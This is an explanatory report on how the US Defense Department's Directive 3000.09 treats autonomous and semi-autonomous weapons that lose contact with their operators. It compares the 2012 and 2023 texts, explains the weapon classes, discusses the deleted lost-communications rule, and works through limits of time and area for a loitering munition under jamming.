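# How DoD Directive 3000.09 treats weapons that lose contact with their operators

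## What the directive is and what it covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's internal policy on weapons that can perform some or all of the steps of finding, choosing and attacking a target without a person. The department first issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers a wide range of weapons, including homing missiles and armed drones that search for their own targets. Several of its rules bear on how such a weapon should behave once its operator can no longer contact it.

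An executive order in September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a secondary name, "Department of War," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress. Official pages now use both names.

### Legal standing and history

A DoD directive is an instruction from the department's leadership to the rest of the department. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, signs it, and it binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and every other body inside the department. It is not a statute, so Congress need not vote on changes to it, although the Pentagon must report them to Congress. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive under President Biden, observed in *Autonomous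 Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Trump administration could revise or replace it. In June 2026 a Senate defence bill would have put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

The law of war and the treaties that the United States has joined bind American forces whatever the directive contains. The directive restates that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must comply with that law and those treaties. A future Deputy Secretary could delete the restatement, but the law would still apply. Horowitz describes most of the directive's requirements as restatements of what every weapon has to satisfy anyway.

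Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. It would expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. The department issued an amended version on 8 May 2017, within the five years. On 25 January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which cancelled the 2012 text.

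The schedule was only one reason for the rewrite. According to Horowitz, advocacy groups outside the Pentagon seemed to think it was hoarding killer robots, while many people inside thought the policy banned autonomous weapons. The technology had also advanced, and the war in Ukraine had shown how electronic warfare affects drones that depend on a pilot's signal.

A third version may be coming, as President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, due by early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive's terminology in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon appears to have published no replacement since, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force, though anyone relying on it should first check the Pentagon's directives website.

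### Why weapons lose contact

Lost contact means that the operator and the weapon cannot exchange messages. An enemy may jam the radio link, or the weapon may fly out of range or behind a hill. A crew may keep radio silence because transmissions give away its position. Damage to an antenna or a relay aircraft also breaks contact, and some missiles carry no link at all. Militaries want weapons that still work without contact, because otherwise an enemy with a good jammer could defend against all of them. Horowitz points to the jamming of remotely piloted systems in Ukraine and to the prospect of a war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Congressional Research Service likewise says autonomous weapons are expected to be used where communications are degraded or denied, because traditional systems may not be able to operate there.

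### What falls inside and outside

The directive applies to the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Roughly, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input once activated, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only what an operator has selected. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It also covers non-lethal and non-physical force, so a drone that jams enemy radars on its own can fall under it.

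The 2023 text leaves out:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people aboard
- unguided munitions
- munitions that the operator guides manually, for instance by laser or along a wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The 2012 list is nearly the same, but it lacks the last item, and its exclusion for unarmed platforms applies only to those with nobody on board.

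Some of these exclusions matter a good deal for weapons that lose contact. A sea mine can sit for months with no link to anyone and then explode when a ship trips its sensor. This closely resembles the behaviour the directive regulates, but the directive excludes mines. It also excludes a surveillance drone that loses its signal and flies itself home, as long as the drone is unarmed. Manually guided munitions are excluded too. The operator steers them all the way to the target, so if the link breaks, the munition goes astray but does not pick a target for itself.

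The exclusion for systems that are not weapons may be the hardest to apply. Software that combines sensor feeds and picks out targets fires nothing itself, but much of the decision to attack may happen inside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for treating such software as a weapon system in its own right and updating the definitions to match. Under the 2023 text, whether the directive covers such software depends on the meaning of "weapon system", for which the text refers readers to the department's general dictionary of military terms.

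Horowitz also holds that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping or experimentation. This is true of the extra approval that some autonomous weapons need from top officials. That process begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development, so a team with an early prototype doesn't need the approval. The claim fits less well with the directive's stated scope, which includes design, development and testing. A team that hopes to see its weapon in service would therefore be unwise to leave the design rules until later.

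### Failure and unintended engagement

The main purpose of both versions of the directive is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive defines both "failures" and "unintended engagements", and these definitions determine much of how it treats lost contact.

The 2023 text defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It lists many possible causes, including communications degradation, jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals), decoys, cyber-attacks, coding errors and human error. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation critical of these weapons, noted that the list repeats the one from 2012 and took this as a continuing acknowledgement of the risks.

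A lost link can cause a failure, but whether it does depends on how the designers intended the weapon to work. A missile built without a data link has not failed just because nobody can call it back. A drone that needs its operator's confirmation before each shot has failed, in the directive's sense, once jamming cuts the operator off, because it can no longer work as designed. The definition also includes "perceived" failures, so an operator looking at a blank screen may have a failure to deal with even if the weapon is working perfectly.

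An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A drone that loses its link and drops into the sea has failed, but it has not engaged anyone. If a drone loses its link and destroys an enemy truck when its operator had sent it to attack only a radar, that is an unintended engagement even if the truck was a lawful target, because the definition depends on intent.

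The 2012 definition was slightly narrower. The use of force had to result in damage, and only operators' intentions counted. The 2023 revision removed the reference to damage and added commanders' intentions, so a shot at the wrong target would now seem to qualify even if it missed. The 2012 text also repeatedly refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". In 2023 this became unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which on a plain reading is broader, since an enemy who cannot take over a drone can still interfere with it by jamming.

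The most consequential change to these definitions is a sentence in the 2023 text that has no counterpart in the 2012 version. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The definition gives no figure for an acceptable level. When a weapon loses its link, it is usually safest for it to stop attacking, but the general duty to minimise failure does not by itself require that, though other rules in the directive may.

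### Human judgment and the "loop"

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack before it happens, and neither version of the directive contains the phrase. Many people, including senior officers, believe that American policy has this requirement.

In 2022, Gregory Allen collected examples of people wrongly saying that Pentagon policy requires a human to authorise lethal force, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy obliged the military to have a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong". The directive expressly exempted from extra review the defensive uses that concerned Pelini's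 office. Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that a human must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and called this well within current policy. Murray may have meant only that policy allowed such a strict rule, but the news outlet that reported his remarks wrongly described the requirement as official Pentagon policy.

The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz writes that it intentionally omits the phrase "in the loop". On this account, human judgment means that a person makes an informed decision before force is used and remains accountable for it. The phrase "in the loop" suggests that a person supervises the weapon continuously, which is untrue of many weapons already in service. For much the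 same reason, the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners favour.

In Horowitz's main example, a commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches a next-generation air-to-air missile in a place where no communications work. The missile switches on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm, and steers to destroy what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz counts two exercises of human judgment, the commander's and the operator's, and sees no difference in kind from today's radar-guided missiles, except that the seeker is smarter.

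A harder example in the same article is a future uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. It launches its own missiles once it has identified a bomber. The human judgment here is the commander's decision to authorise the mission, perhaps long before any shot. Horowitz accepts that this works better in some settings than others. Ships and aircraft in open sea or sky are comparatively easy to tell apart from their surroundings. An autonomous tank would meet a far greater variety of situations, so it would probably need much more human oversight and a narrower mission.

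Horowitz helped to write the 2023 text and has an interest in defending it, but the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase in the same way. Human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In an August 2018 paper, the US government explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Critics think the word is too flexible to constrain anybody. The 2023 text also dropped "human" from in front of "operator" in several places, but Human Rights Watch noted that this doesn't allow software to fill the role, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

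The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop persists at the Pentagon. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The first claim is defensible if "loop" means the chain of command, since somebody always approves a mission and sends the forces. The second is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" and sets out how the department may approve such weapons. The official may have described how American forces have behaved in practice, but the directive does not require them to keep an operator in the loop.

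The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Allen's statement that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy is therefore too broad, though it is true of this directive.

The directive allows people to exercise the necessary judgment before a weapon loses contact with its operator. Whether the weapon may then attack depends on how the directive classifies it and on the limits its commander and operator have set. A true human-in-the-loop rule would instead bar a conventional weapon from attacking whenever the link was down.

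## Classifying the weapon, and the 2012 rule on lost communications

A designer has to classify a weapon before deciding how it should behave without a link to its operator. The class also helps determine whether the weapon needs senior review, in which top Pentagon officials give extra approval before formal development and again before fielding. Until 2023 the directive contained a rule on lost communications, which applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms.

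### The three classes

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself. If it loses contact with its operator, it is still classified as autonomous and can still attack, but the operator can no longer change the plan.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's 2023 text allows such a weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the ones selected, time the shot and home in at the end, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The definition does not mention a communication link. If the operator selected a target before losing contact, the weapon can finish the attack and remain semi-autonomous. If not, it has to hold its fire, because picking a target by itself would make it autonomous.

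The directive treats an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as a kind of autonomous weapon. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but is designed to let operators stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Lost contact causes the most trouble for this class because the weapon doesn't need permission to fire, so it can keep firing after the link fails and the operator can no longer stop it.

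The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists communications degradation among the causes of failure. This seems to require a way to intervene that survives a lost link, such as a crew member close enough to reach the off switch. A radio alone is not enough, because a good jammer can block it. The 2023 text does not state what an operator-supervised weapon becomes when its link fails. It may stay operator-supervised, since the definition refers to how the weapon "is designed". Alternatively, a weapon that operators can stop only by radio, where the enemy is likely to jam it, may never have met the definition and may have been simply autonomous from the start. This stricter reading makes better sense of the words about failure, which would otherwise add little.

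A weapon's classification affects its approval because the directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The 2023 text also makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. A commander who expects heavy jamming would therefore be unwise to rely on a weapon's classification as supervised. A designer can avoid most of the problem by making the weapon stop firing automatically when it loses contact with its operator.

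### Why a type of target is not a specific target group

Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 text used but did not define. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The definition excludes a general class of targets and a specific type of target, such as one model of tank.

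In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), an annotated copy of the new text, Paul Scharre calls this the directive's most significant clarification and writes that the phrase had caused considerable confusion. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text.

The definition excludes types because an operator who selects a model of tank has only described what a target looks like. There may be no such tank in the area, or one may be parked beside a hospital. When an operator selects a particular tank formation, by contrast, somebody has seen those vehicles in a certain place and judged them worth attacking. If selecting a type were enough, almost any autonomous weapon could pass as semi-autonomous, since somebody always decides what goes into its library of targets.

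Even with the definition, a group can stop being discrete. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the area they were sent to search, and that the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment. An operator with a working link could look again and select new targets, but drones that have lost contact have only the original selection, which may no longer match anything on the ground. A designer who wants to keep such a weapon in the semi-autonomous class therefore has good reason to keep the time between selection and attack short.

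### A homing missile that locks on after launch

Some homing missiles leave the launcher before their seekers have found anything. A warship's crew might pick out an enemy vessel on radar, estimate where it will be when the missile arrives, and fire towards that spot. Partway there, the missile switches on its seeker and homes in on what it detects. The directive calls the area the seeker can cover at that moment its "acquisition basket".

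Both versions of the directive classify this missile as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator selected. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes "fire and forget" weapons as using autonomous functions against targets a human has identified. Losing contact with the missile doesn't change its classification, because the operator chose the target before launch.

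The classification depends on the crew's procedures as well as the hardware. If a crew fired the same missile in a direction where it merely hoped to find enemy ships, that would look much more like autonomous use under the wording of the definition. Even when a crew follows procedures that maximise the probability of hitting only the selected targets, a ferry might sail into the basket, and the crew would usually have no way to call the missile back. Lipton (2023) reported in the New York Times that homing munitions such as the AIM-120 air-to-air missile generally cannot be recalled, and quoted Scharre comparing them to an attack dog that police send after a suspect.

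Horowitz made a similar point to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), an interview about the directive. In his example, a pilot who believes an enemy radar is a legitimate target fires a radar-seeking missile. The missile later turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz acknowledged that the radar might be on top of a school or hospital.

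### A loitering munition sent against a type of radar

A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Suppose an operator sends one to circle over a valley and attack any radar of a given type. The operator has selected a type of radar and an area, but no particular radar, so the munition is an autonomous weapon.

The Israeli Harpy has worked in roughly this way since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, Scharre's book *Army of None* makes the same distinction between loitering munitions, which search for targets and decide to attack them with no possibility of human intervention, and homing missiles, which are semi-autonomous.

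The Harpy and the pilot's missile in Horowitz's example both home in on radar signals without supervision, and they might destroy the same radar. They fall into different classes because the pilot intended to hit a particular radar. A loitering munition could therefore also be semi-autonomous if its operator sent it against one radar site whose location was already known.

Cameras and image-recognition software extend the same method to other targets. Horowitz described to Schneider a loitering munition that flies to an area and checks one object after another until its software recognises a Russian tank, which it then destroys. This munition is also autonomous if the operator has specified only the kind of tank, because the directive gives a model of tank as its example of what does not count as a specific target group.

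Adding a data link that lets an operator call off the attack might make the munition operator-supervised. It would still need senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defensive uses. Losing the link would therefore remove a safeguard from a radar-hunting munition without changing who has to approve the weapon.

### A ship's close-in defence gun

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft just before they hit a ship. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and gave the Phalanx as an example. When more missiles approach than people can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks out and engages them. The US Navy describes the gun as performing its own search, detection and evaluation, according to the chapter *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

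The gun selects its own targets, so it is autonomous. Sailors can watch it and switch it off, which makes it operator-supervised. Both versions of the directive exempt it from senior review when it defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as it does not select people as targets.

Lost contact is a minor problem on a crewed ship, because people are still aboard if damage cuts the connection between the gun and the control room. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption required supervised weapons to be located with people, who would have physical control and could, for example, shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

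The 2023 text removed that requirement. It exempts some supervised weapons that are located away from the base or ship they defend but linked to it by a network, and others that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The link may then be the only way to stop the weapon. If an enemy jammed it, nobody could switch the weapon off, and it would keep operating unless it had been designed to stop by itself. The uncertainty about how to classify an operator-supervised weapon that has lost its link mattered much less in 2012, when the exempt weapons had people beside them.

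### An armed drone with a remote pilot

An armed drone whose pilot selects every target is semi-autonomous if it automates some of the work of finding or hitting those targets. If its link fails, it can fly home, circle until the signal returns, or finish an attack the pilot had begun and still be semi-autonomous, but looking for something else to attack would make it autonomous.

Several recent weapons can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition with a remote pilot, could pursue a selected target without their data connection, according to Tan. Horowitz told Schneider about Ukrainian drones with "last-mile autonomy", which continue to the target if jamming cuts the link in the final kilometre. Such a drone may carry a library of the targets it is allowed to hit. It remains semi-autonomous if it uses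 the library to track the vehicle its pilot chose. But if that vehicle drives into a tunnel and the drone picks another target from the library, it has selected a target without an operator.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, shows how much the software in a semi-autonomous weapon can do. Tan reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight paths after losing radio contact, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The aircraft parked at one airfield would probably count as a specific target group, so an American drone that worked this way could plausibly be classified as semi-autonomous.

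It can be hard for outside observers to tell what a drone did after losing contact with its operator. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

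### Does the semi-autonomous class admit too much?

Mark Gubrud (2015) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the semi-autonomous class includes weapons that find their own targets. Such a weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, leaving the operator only to select the target. The 2012 text did not specify whether an operator could select a target by naming it or by giving its type, location or behaviour. The operator could also select the target before the weapon began to search, so in Gubrud's view a semi-autonomous weapon could be sent on a hunting mission.

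Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. A video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile avoiding unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, identifying one ship among several and planning its final approach, all without contact with any human decision-maker. Gubrud asked Pentagon research officials in 2013 whether this was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. John Markoff of the New York Times later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, so it did not need senior review.

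Gubrud thinks this missile does make decisions. Its computers compare uncertain sensor readings with a database and score how well a ship matches. The missile attacks if the score is high enough, and the designers can't set the threshold at certainty, because then it would never hit anything. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention. This definition covers older homing missiles, but Gubrud would exempt them from any ban.

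By Gubrud's account, Scharre and Horowitz replied that the definition should focus on the human's decision. They defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets that a human "has decided are to be engaged". They preferred not to speak of the weapon's own "decisions" because that could raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. They also pointed to the Wren, a Nazi-era German torpedo that could home in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If that torpedo was autonomous, they argued, the whole debate was unwarranted. Gubrud answered that the concern was about future weapons, and that under their definition even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human nominated its targets.

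A CNAS (2016) brief by Scharre and Sayler suggests that they would count a weapon as autonomous if it were free to select its own targets over a wide area, according to parameters that people programmed in advance.

The 2023 text settles part of this argument, because an operator can no longer claim to have selected a specific target group by naming a type. The anti-ship missile would probably still be semi-autonomous, though, as long as its crew had a particular group of ships in mind. The 2023 text also defines "target selection" as the "identification" of a target for engagement, where the earlier text defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. That could help Gubrud's case, since the missile's software identifies ships. But the same glossary lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets" automatically, so the new wording may not change much.

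The two sides hardly disagree about how the missile behaves. Scharre and Horowitz's definition makes it easier to say who was responsible for an attack, since somebody chose that fleet. It is less useful for judging the risk of hitting the wrong ship, which depends on how well the software distinguishes ships and how long ago a person last checked what was there. Gubrud has a good point here, because a missile that searches for a long time out of contact can make the same mistake whether or not its crew had a particular fleet in mind. The directive addresses this risk mainly through testing and limits on time and area, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

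### The 2012 rule

From 2012 until January 2023, the directive also had a rule specifically for lost contact. Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they did not autonomously select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. The 2017 amendment was administrative and did not change the rule.

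Suppose a jammer cut the link after a pilot had selected one truck in a convoy. Under the rule, the drone could still destroy that truck but could not go on to attack another. The same restriction applied when communications were degraded but not lost.

The rule did not require a weapon to stop attacking when it lost contact. It did not cover missiles fired from crewed ships and aircraft, and it did not bind autonomous weapons, so it would not have stopped a munition like the Harpy from searching for and attacking radars. It is unclear whether a loitering munition counted as an "unmanned platform", because the glossary defined that term broadly enough to include one, but the rule listed platforms and munitions separately.

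The rule also overlapped with the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which already required that the weapon be intended to engage only selected targets. But the definition concerned the weapon's intended use, while the rule required designers to make sure that a communications failure did not lead it to engage other targets.

Paragraph 4.d suggests that the rule worked as a condition for skipping senior review, although the word "must" makes it look like a prohibition. That paragraph required review of any "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapon intended for use outside the policies in 4.c. Apart from the lost-communications rule, 4.c.(1) allowed semi-autonomous weapons to apply any kind of force, so that rule seems to be the only part of 4.c.(1) that such a weapon could fail. If failing it did not lead to review, the reference to semi-autonomous weapons in 4.d would have had very little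 effect. On this reading, senior officials could have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing contact.

There is little evidence that the rule ever sent a drone to senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Designers may all have followed the rule, or nobody may have checked, because, as Scharre points out, the acquisition process did not then require programmes to determine whether their weapons needed review.

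### What changed in 2023

The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. The paragraph that replaced 4.c.(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no "modes of operation in which they are intended to function" as autonomous weapons. Scharre takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, though some defensive and non-lethal uses have their own exemptions. The new review requirement also refers only to autonomous weapons, while the old one referred to "autonomous or semi-autonomous" ones. That fits with the removal of the only condition a semi-autonomous weapon could have failed.

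For an armed drone with a remote pilot, the two versions seem to compare as follows.

| What the drone does when its link fails | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home or circles without attacking | No senior review | No senior review |
| Finishes an attack on the target its pilot selected | No senior review | No senior review |
| Searches for new targets and attacks them, as its designers intended | Senior review, unless exempt | Senior review, unless exempt |
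| Could attack new targets because of a flaw or unused software, though nobody intends it to | Fails the lost-communications rule | Probably no senior review, but general duties to limit failures apply |

The deletion therefore changes little for a drone that is meant to find new targets after losing contact. That behaviour is an autonomous mode, which leads to senior review under either version. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it also applies to weapons on crewed platforms.

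The deletion matters in the last row. The 2012 rule concerned how the drone was designed, while the 2023 exemption depends on what people intend. The flow chart in the 2023 text similarly includes the question of whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. This leaves some room for weapons whose software can do more than their operators plan to allow. Tan observes that militaries field some weapons that can operate autonomously but are semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. One example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission under an operator's supervision. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision on whether to attack.

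A drone of this kind might lose its link in the middle of a mission. Under the 2012 rule, its design had to prevent it from attacking targets that nobody had selected. Under the 2023 text, the programme could argue that its procedures always require an operator's decision, so the drone has no intended autonomous mode and needs no senior review. The designers would still have to minimise failures that could cause unintended engagements. They would also have to make the drone either end an engagement that it could not complete within its limits or get an operator's input before continuing. These duties overlap with much of the 2012 rule but are more general. Engineers could test the 2012 rule simply by cutting the link and checking whether the drone attacked a target that nobody had selected.

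### The missing explanation

The Pentagon seems never to have explained publicly why it deleted the rule, and neither have the commentators best placed to do so. Scharre annotated the paragraph where the sentence used to be and discussed the new wording on autonomous modes, but did not mention the deletion. Scharre had promised to comment only on the most significant changes, and may not have considered this one of them. Lauren Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), an article for the legal site Lawfare, described the revision as providing clarity without substantial changes, and did not discuss the rule either. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that a Pentagon official also called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz talked to Schneider about drones that keep going under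 jamming but did not bring up the deletion.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the 2023 text had dropped references to "loss of control", but these were separate from the rule on lost communications.

The most likely explanation is that the drafters considered the rule redundant, because a drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs review anyway. They may also have wanted to avoid discouraging weapons that can keep fighting when jammed. But the 2012 rule already allowed a drone to finish attacking a target its pilot had selected, so they did not need to delete the rule to permit that kind of last-mile autonomy.

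## Setting limits of time and area on an engagement

Since 2023 the directive has had no rule specifically about lost communications, so limits of time and area matter more when a weapon loses contact. The commander and operator set these limits before launch, and the weapon is supposed to stay within them whether or not its link is working.

### The two wordings

The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 called for weapons that "complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2023 version keeps this time limit and adds limits on geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which must also be consistent with those intentions. Under both versions, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing.

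Both versions repeat the requirement in the list of things senior officials check before a weapon enters formal development. The 2023 list refers to "applicable" parameters where the main policy refers to "relevant" constraints, but this probably makes no practical difference. The text gives no examples of these other constraints, which might include daylight, weather, altitude or the number of shots.

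Scharre describes the geographic limit as new and concludes that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". The requirement does rule out a weapon with no limits, but it allows very wide ones. The time limit in the 2012 text already restricted area indirectly, because a weapon can only travel so far in a given time. But a weapon with long endurance could still travel far. For example, an uncrewed submarine moving at 5 km/h for 30 days could travel 3,600 km.

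### Why the limits matter most without a link

An operator with a working link can make up for a badly chosen limit. If refugees walk into the search area, an operator watching the video can call the weapon off. Once the link fails, the weapon has only what people gave it before launch, mainly a description of its target and limits on where and when it may attack. Software that recognises a tank may not recognise that a family is sheltering behind it. The limits therefore have to protect people when the operator can't, by keeping the weapon to a place and a period that somebody has already judged acceptable.

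The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that helped create the Geneva Conventions, also makes a legal argument for limits. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgment to a machine. But someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and time in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC argues that nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

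This argument depends partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that began when a person activated the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. It compares these weapons to landmines, because a treaty on mines applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. If an attack began only when the weapon picked a target, the legal checks would be required when nobody could carry them out.

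### What the wording leaves open

Neither version of the directive sets a numerical limit on time or area. The directive covers ships' guns that fire for a few seconds as well as vehicles that might patrol for weeks, so no single figure would suit both. But without figures, the limits are left almost entirely to the commander and operator. If a commander wants a weapon to search a whole province for 12 hours, a weapon that stays in the province and stops after 12 hours meets the directive's requirement on time and area. The law of war or the requirement for appropriate human judgment might still rule out the mission.

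The directive does not require anyone to record the intended limits, which could make it hard to establish afterwards whether a weapon exceeded them. It also does not explain what happens if the commander and operator intend different limits, in which case the operator would be wise to program the narrower ones.

Neither glossary defines "engagement", which is a more serious gap. The word could mean only the final attack on one target. The definition of an autonomous weapon supports this reading somewhat, since it refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets, as though these were separate steps. Under this reading, a loitering munition could search all day, and the time limit would apply only to its last dive. The word could instead cover the whole period in which the weapon might attack something.

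The broader reading makes more sense of the requirement. A dive lasts a few seconds, which is rarely enough time to get an operator's input before continuing. Scharre's conclusion also seems to depend on this reading, because a limit on the dive alone would let a weapon search indefinitely. The safer choice for a designer is to measure the time limit from when the operator activates the weapon.

The wording also sets no limit on the number of weapons or attacks. A commander could send one munition or a hundred into an area, and a reusable drone could attack several targets there, unless someone treats the number of attacks as one of the "other relevant" constraints.

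### A worked example

Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition to look for enemy radars. It flies at 100 km/h and has a time limit of 40 minutes, so it can reach any point within about 67 km of the launcher. That circle covers about 14,000 square km, roughly the size of Connecticut. The time limit alone could have satisfied the directive's 2012 text.

If the operator also restricts the munition to a 10 by 10 km box, the area in which it may attack falls to 100 square km, less than 1% of the circle.

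The time limit also restricts how much of the box the munition can search. If the nearest edge is 30 km from the launcher, the munition takes 18 minutes to get there and has 22 minutes left, enough to fly about 37 km. If its seeker covers a strip 1 km wide, it can search at most about 37 of the box's 100 square km. The commander doesn't know in advance which part it will search, and so has to be satisfied that an attack would be acceptable anywhere in the box.

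The munition can stay inside the box only if it can determine its position. Many drones rely on satellite navigation, and an enemy who jams the operator's link may well jam that too. Suppose that under jamming the munition's position estimate could be wrong by up to 1.5 km in any direction (the real error would depend on its backup navigation and how long the jamming lasted). If the estimate put the munition just inside the edge of the box, it could be nearly 1.5 km outside.

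To keep the munition inside the original box, the designers have to move every edge of the programmed box inwards by 1.5 km. Each side shrinks from 10 km to 10 − (2 × 1.5) = 7 km, so jamming cuts the usable search area by about half, from 100 to 49 square km. If the designers left the programmed box at full size, the munition could attack anywhere in an area of about 167 square km, including land that nobody had checked.

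The error usually grows the longer a weapon goes without a reliable position. When the error reaches 3 km, the safe box measures only 4 by 4 km. At 5 km there is no safe box left, and the munition cannot be guaranteed to stay within its limits anywhere. A fixed margin would therefore be too small late in a long flight or needlessly large early on. Software that shrinks the box as the error grows would be better.

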